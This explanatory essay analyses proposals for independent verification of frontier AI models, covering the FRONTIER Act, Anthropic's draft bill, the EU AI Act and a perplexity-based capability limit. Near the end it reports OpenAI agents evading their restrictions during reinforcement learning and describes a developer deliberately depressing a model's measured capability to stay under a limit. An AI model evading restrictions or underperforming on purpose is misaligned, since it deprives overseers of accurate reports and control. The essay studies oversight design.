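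The rules for verifiers are more promising. An applicant for a licence would have to submit its methods, staff qualifications and plan for correcting problems, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

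This would change Brightwater's incentives considerably. In the earlier example, an honest failing report cost it $1 million on average and a false pass cost $100,000. Suppose Brightwater now verifies six developers, and each is worth $2 million to it. Losing its licence would cost $12 million, so with a 5% chance of exposure a false pass would cost

0.05 × $12 million = $600,000

An honest report would still cost more, but only until the chance of exposure rose above 8.3%, compared with 50% before. Revoking licences would therefore work much better alongside some back-checks. The rule may also encourage verifiers to report every small weakness in case one later matters, which could make the serious findings harder to spot.

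A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

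The word "imminent" limits this power considerably. If Brightwater concluded that Heron's safeguards were inadequate but did not believe a catastrophe was close, the government could not issue an emergency order. Larkfield would also gain some protection from arbitrary action, because the government would have to give its reasons and state what would end the order. It did not do this publicly when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

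The sponsors argue that the bill would set one national standard and focus on the few companies that build the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and takes no corporate donations, also supports it. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer might welcome the audits partly because the bill would also block states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A summary of the bill lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those it targets.

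*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more practical criticism that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, even though the Under Secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and oversee them. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director suggest that the new office could struggle badly if Congress did not also provide money and staff.

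The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act followed a much longer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release on 4 June. The FRONTIER Act blocks state laws only on catastrophic risk and leaves states free to protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

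Senators have discussed stronger powers. In September, negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate plan, which is not yet a bill. Its principles include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a testing role for the federal government.

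On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The last demand conflicts with both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft. A single standard would save companies from meeting several sets of rules, but states could not strengthen it if Congress chose a weak one.

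Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

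The two proposals differ over courts mainly in whether the government or the developer has to wait for a ruling. Suppose Brightwater finds that Heron can help almost anyone attack a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend Heron the same day if there was no time for notice, and Larkfield would then have to challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, Heron would stay available until a judge agreed with the government. Judges can act quickly in an emergency, but they would need to understand complicated evidence in a few hours.

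Anthropic's experience in June gives it a fair reason to want a judge involved before a suspension, though it is also a developer proposing limits on the government's power over developers. A short provisional order with a hearing soon afterwards seems the better compromise, because a company losing some days of sales to a mistaken suspension is less serious than the deaths a mistaken delay could cause.

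Dropping licences would let more evaluators start work immediately, and would prevent officials from punishing an evaluator for an unwelcome report by taking away its licence. But Larkfield could then hire a firm that nobody had checked, which is the problem Desai sees in the accord.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the risks. The AI Act does not require outsiders to do the testing.

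That expectation comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. The code allows two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment.
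- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, since a minor update rarely needs a complete new assessment and a developer cannot hire evaluators when none are available. But the developer itself decides whether the first exception applies, partly from the new model's scores on lighter benchmarks. If Larkfield's staff elicited only four fifths of a new model's ability, the model could look no more capable than Heron, and Larkfield could skip the outside test that might have revealed the mistake. Developers could come to use the second exception often while evaluators are scarce, and a company that offered poor terms might be less likely to find one.

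The code is more specific than the White House accord about access. Under the code, testers should get enough time, computing power and information, as well as versions of the model with few safeguards when a test requires them. Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and its written reasoning after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They promise not to train on those evaluators' questions without permission, which would protect Brightwater's private tests.

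Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can try to show its compliance in another way. Larkfield could argue that its own tests were good enough, and the European Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

If Larkfield does not comply, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million if that turnover were €10 billion. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, only four months ago, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission will demand outside testing from a company that resists.

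### Whether outside review should be compulsory

The main reason to make outside testing mandatory is that developers can otherwise withdraw, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. As ARI wrote in its letter, voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Developers are also most likely to withdraw when they expect a bad result, so the published reports may mostly cover companies and models with fewer problems.

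A law would also remove the disadvantage that companies now face if they let evaluators in and their competitors do not.

Opponents can reply that the methods are not ready. Cotra's warning about premature talk of "auditing" applies here, because a law could turn a doubtful test into an official one that everyone has to pass for years. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by letting each verifier propose its own methods and by revoking licences when methods become obsolete. But with that flexibility, two verifiers may apply different standards, and Larkfield could pick the easier one. Requiring all verifiers to share some tests, and having the government rerun a sample, would limit this.

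The immaturity of testing methods is also a weaker objection to some duties than to others. Reviewers don't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether Larkfield switched off its monitoring for a week, or whether the model on sale is the one that outsiders tested. A law could begin by requiring access, honest records and publication, and postpone a formal verdict of "safe" until evaluators can support one.

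The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem, but a rough calculation suggests that it is manageable for the largest companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at six companies would take

28 × 4 × 6 = 672 person-weeks

or about 15 people working 46 weeks a year. Covering four subjects in similar depth would take about 60. That is more than twice METR's technical staff of about 25, and it leaves out back-checks, management and smaller developers. Evaluators could probably recruit that many people within a few years, particularly if a law guaranteed that there would be work for them, but not by 31 December.

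Legally required reviews can also produce reports based on very little checking. In Gujarat, compulsory audits created a market for cheap, reassuring reports, and auditors became much more honest only when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem through its licences and its ban on financial interests, but developers would still choose their verifiers, as audited firms did under Gujarat's old system. The Act would also require yearly government reports on whether verifiers remain independent, which might at least expose a similar failure sooner.

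Delay is a weaker objection to the current proposals, since none of those in the table makes a company wait for approval. It would matter more under a stricter law. If each release had to wait 20 working days for outside tests, a company with four releases a year would wait up to 80 working days a year, although some of the outside testing could overlap with the company's own. The wait would also hold back useful models, including ones that help defenders find security flaws. A law could reduce these delays by requiring the wait only for models that are much more capable than their predecessors or that will run with weaker safeguards.

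Without a waiting period before release, an auditor who reviews a company once a year may not examine a dangerous model until millions of people have used it. Larkfield could release Heron in March, replace it in September, and receive the auditor's criticism of it in December. The audit would still help the company improve its procedures, but it would come too late to block Heron's release.

### Who would check a limit on capability

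On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

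OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage contains N tokens, and the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, and lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity suits outside checking because it needs no scaffolding, human graders or judgement about what counts as a success. Two teams with the same model and text should get almost exactly the same score.

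The companies would still have to settle some details, such as the unit of measurement. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole passage the same probability, because 16¹⁰⁰ = 4²⁰⁰, but their perplexities are 16 and 4. The companies could avoid this discrepancy by measuring the probability per character.

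Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's agents began to evade their restrictions during reinforcement learning in May, so the limit could encourage one of the practices that most needs monitoring.

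Companies usually want to report high benchmark scores, but a capability limit would also give Larkfield a reason to make Heron look bad at predicting text, to stay below the limit. Some further training lowers a model's score on this measure without making the model less useful. An outside checker would therefore need to choose the checkpoint, measure its log-probabilities directly, and use text that Larkfield had never seen.

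Even then, the checker would know only about the models Larkfield had disclosed. Ruling out a secret, more capable model would require access that Brundage and colleagues place at their third assurance level, which they did not yet consider feasible. The checker would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate for passing the limit, and perplexity does not measure that.

Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's staff examine its checkpoints, even though competitors would have a strong motive to catch each other cheating. A licensed verifier with access to several companies would be a better choice than a competitor, and so would CAISI if it had more money and the power to demand access. The auditors the six signatories promised to hire by 31 December could take a first step sooner by measuring each company's best internal model on the same secret text and publishing the results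 together.
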